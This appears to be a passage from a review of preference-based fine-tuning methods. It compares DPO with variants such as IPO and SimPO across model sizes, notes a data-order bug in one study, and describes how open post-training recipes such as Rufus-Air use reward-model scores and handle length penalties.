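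Li's study of DPO variants, which found none significantly better than DPO, has a different weakness. A software fault made supposedly separate runs process the data in the same order, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs, so the significance tests are not very reliable. Li corrected the fault and reran a few methods three times each with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model then solved 52.2% of the GSM8K test problems when trained with IPO and 49.1% with DPO, a difference several times larger than the variation between runs.

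That looks like a real gain from a finite target, but it did not carry over to a larger model. With 7 billion parameters, DPO solved 83.9% and IPO 81.4%. SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, and first at 7 billion, with 85.8%. Li used default settings throughout, which may have suited one size better than another and so caused some of these reversals. The reversals are still a reason not to assume that VCB's lead over DPO, which Mao and colleagues measured at 2.8 billion parameters, would hold for larger models.

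### What developers use

In late 2025, *When Data is the Algorithm* called DPO the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment and credited its simplicity and efficiency. The paper also uses reward scores, but to choose the training data, and it leaves the DPO loss unchanged. It scored and filtered several public DPO datasets to build UltraMix, a smaller mixture that gave better results than larger individual datasets.

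Recent open recipes use reward values in different ways, though three model families are too few to show a trend. NVIDIA used RPO for some of its Llama-Nemotron models in 2025 and GRPO for the largest. Apertus moved from QRPO to DPO in 2026 and used a judge's scores to choose which responses to pair. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open post-training recipe, ends with online reinforcement learning on a reward model's raw scores.

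The Rufus-Air recipe also shows that the difficulties with reward values persist in online training. When its developers tried prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward model had trouble scoring the responses reliably, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions, so they used prompts from Anthropic-HH instead. Their final run lowers the score of an overlong response only if its raw reward is above zero. *Rufus-Air* notes that Bradley-Terry scores "carry no shared zero across datasets", and the model's zero point is also arbitrary for each prompt. The run may therefore penalise one of two equally long-winded answers to different prompts and not the other, for no good reason.
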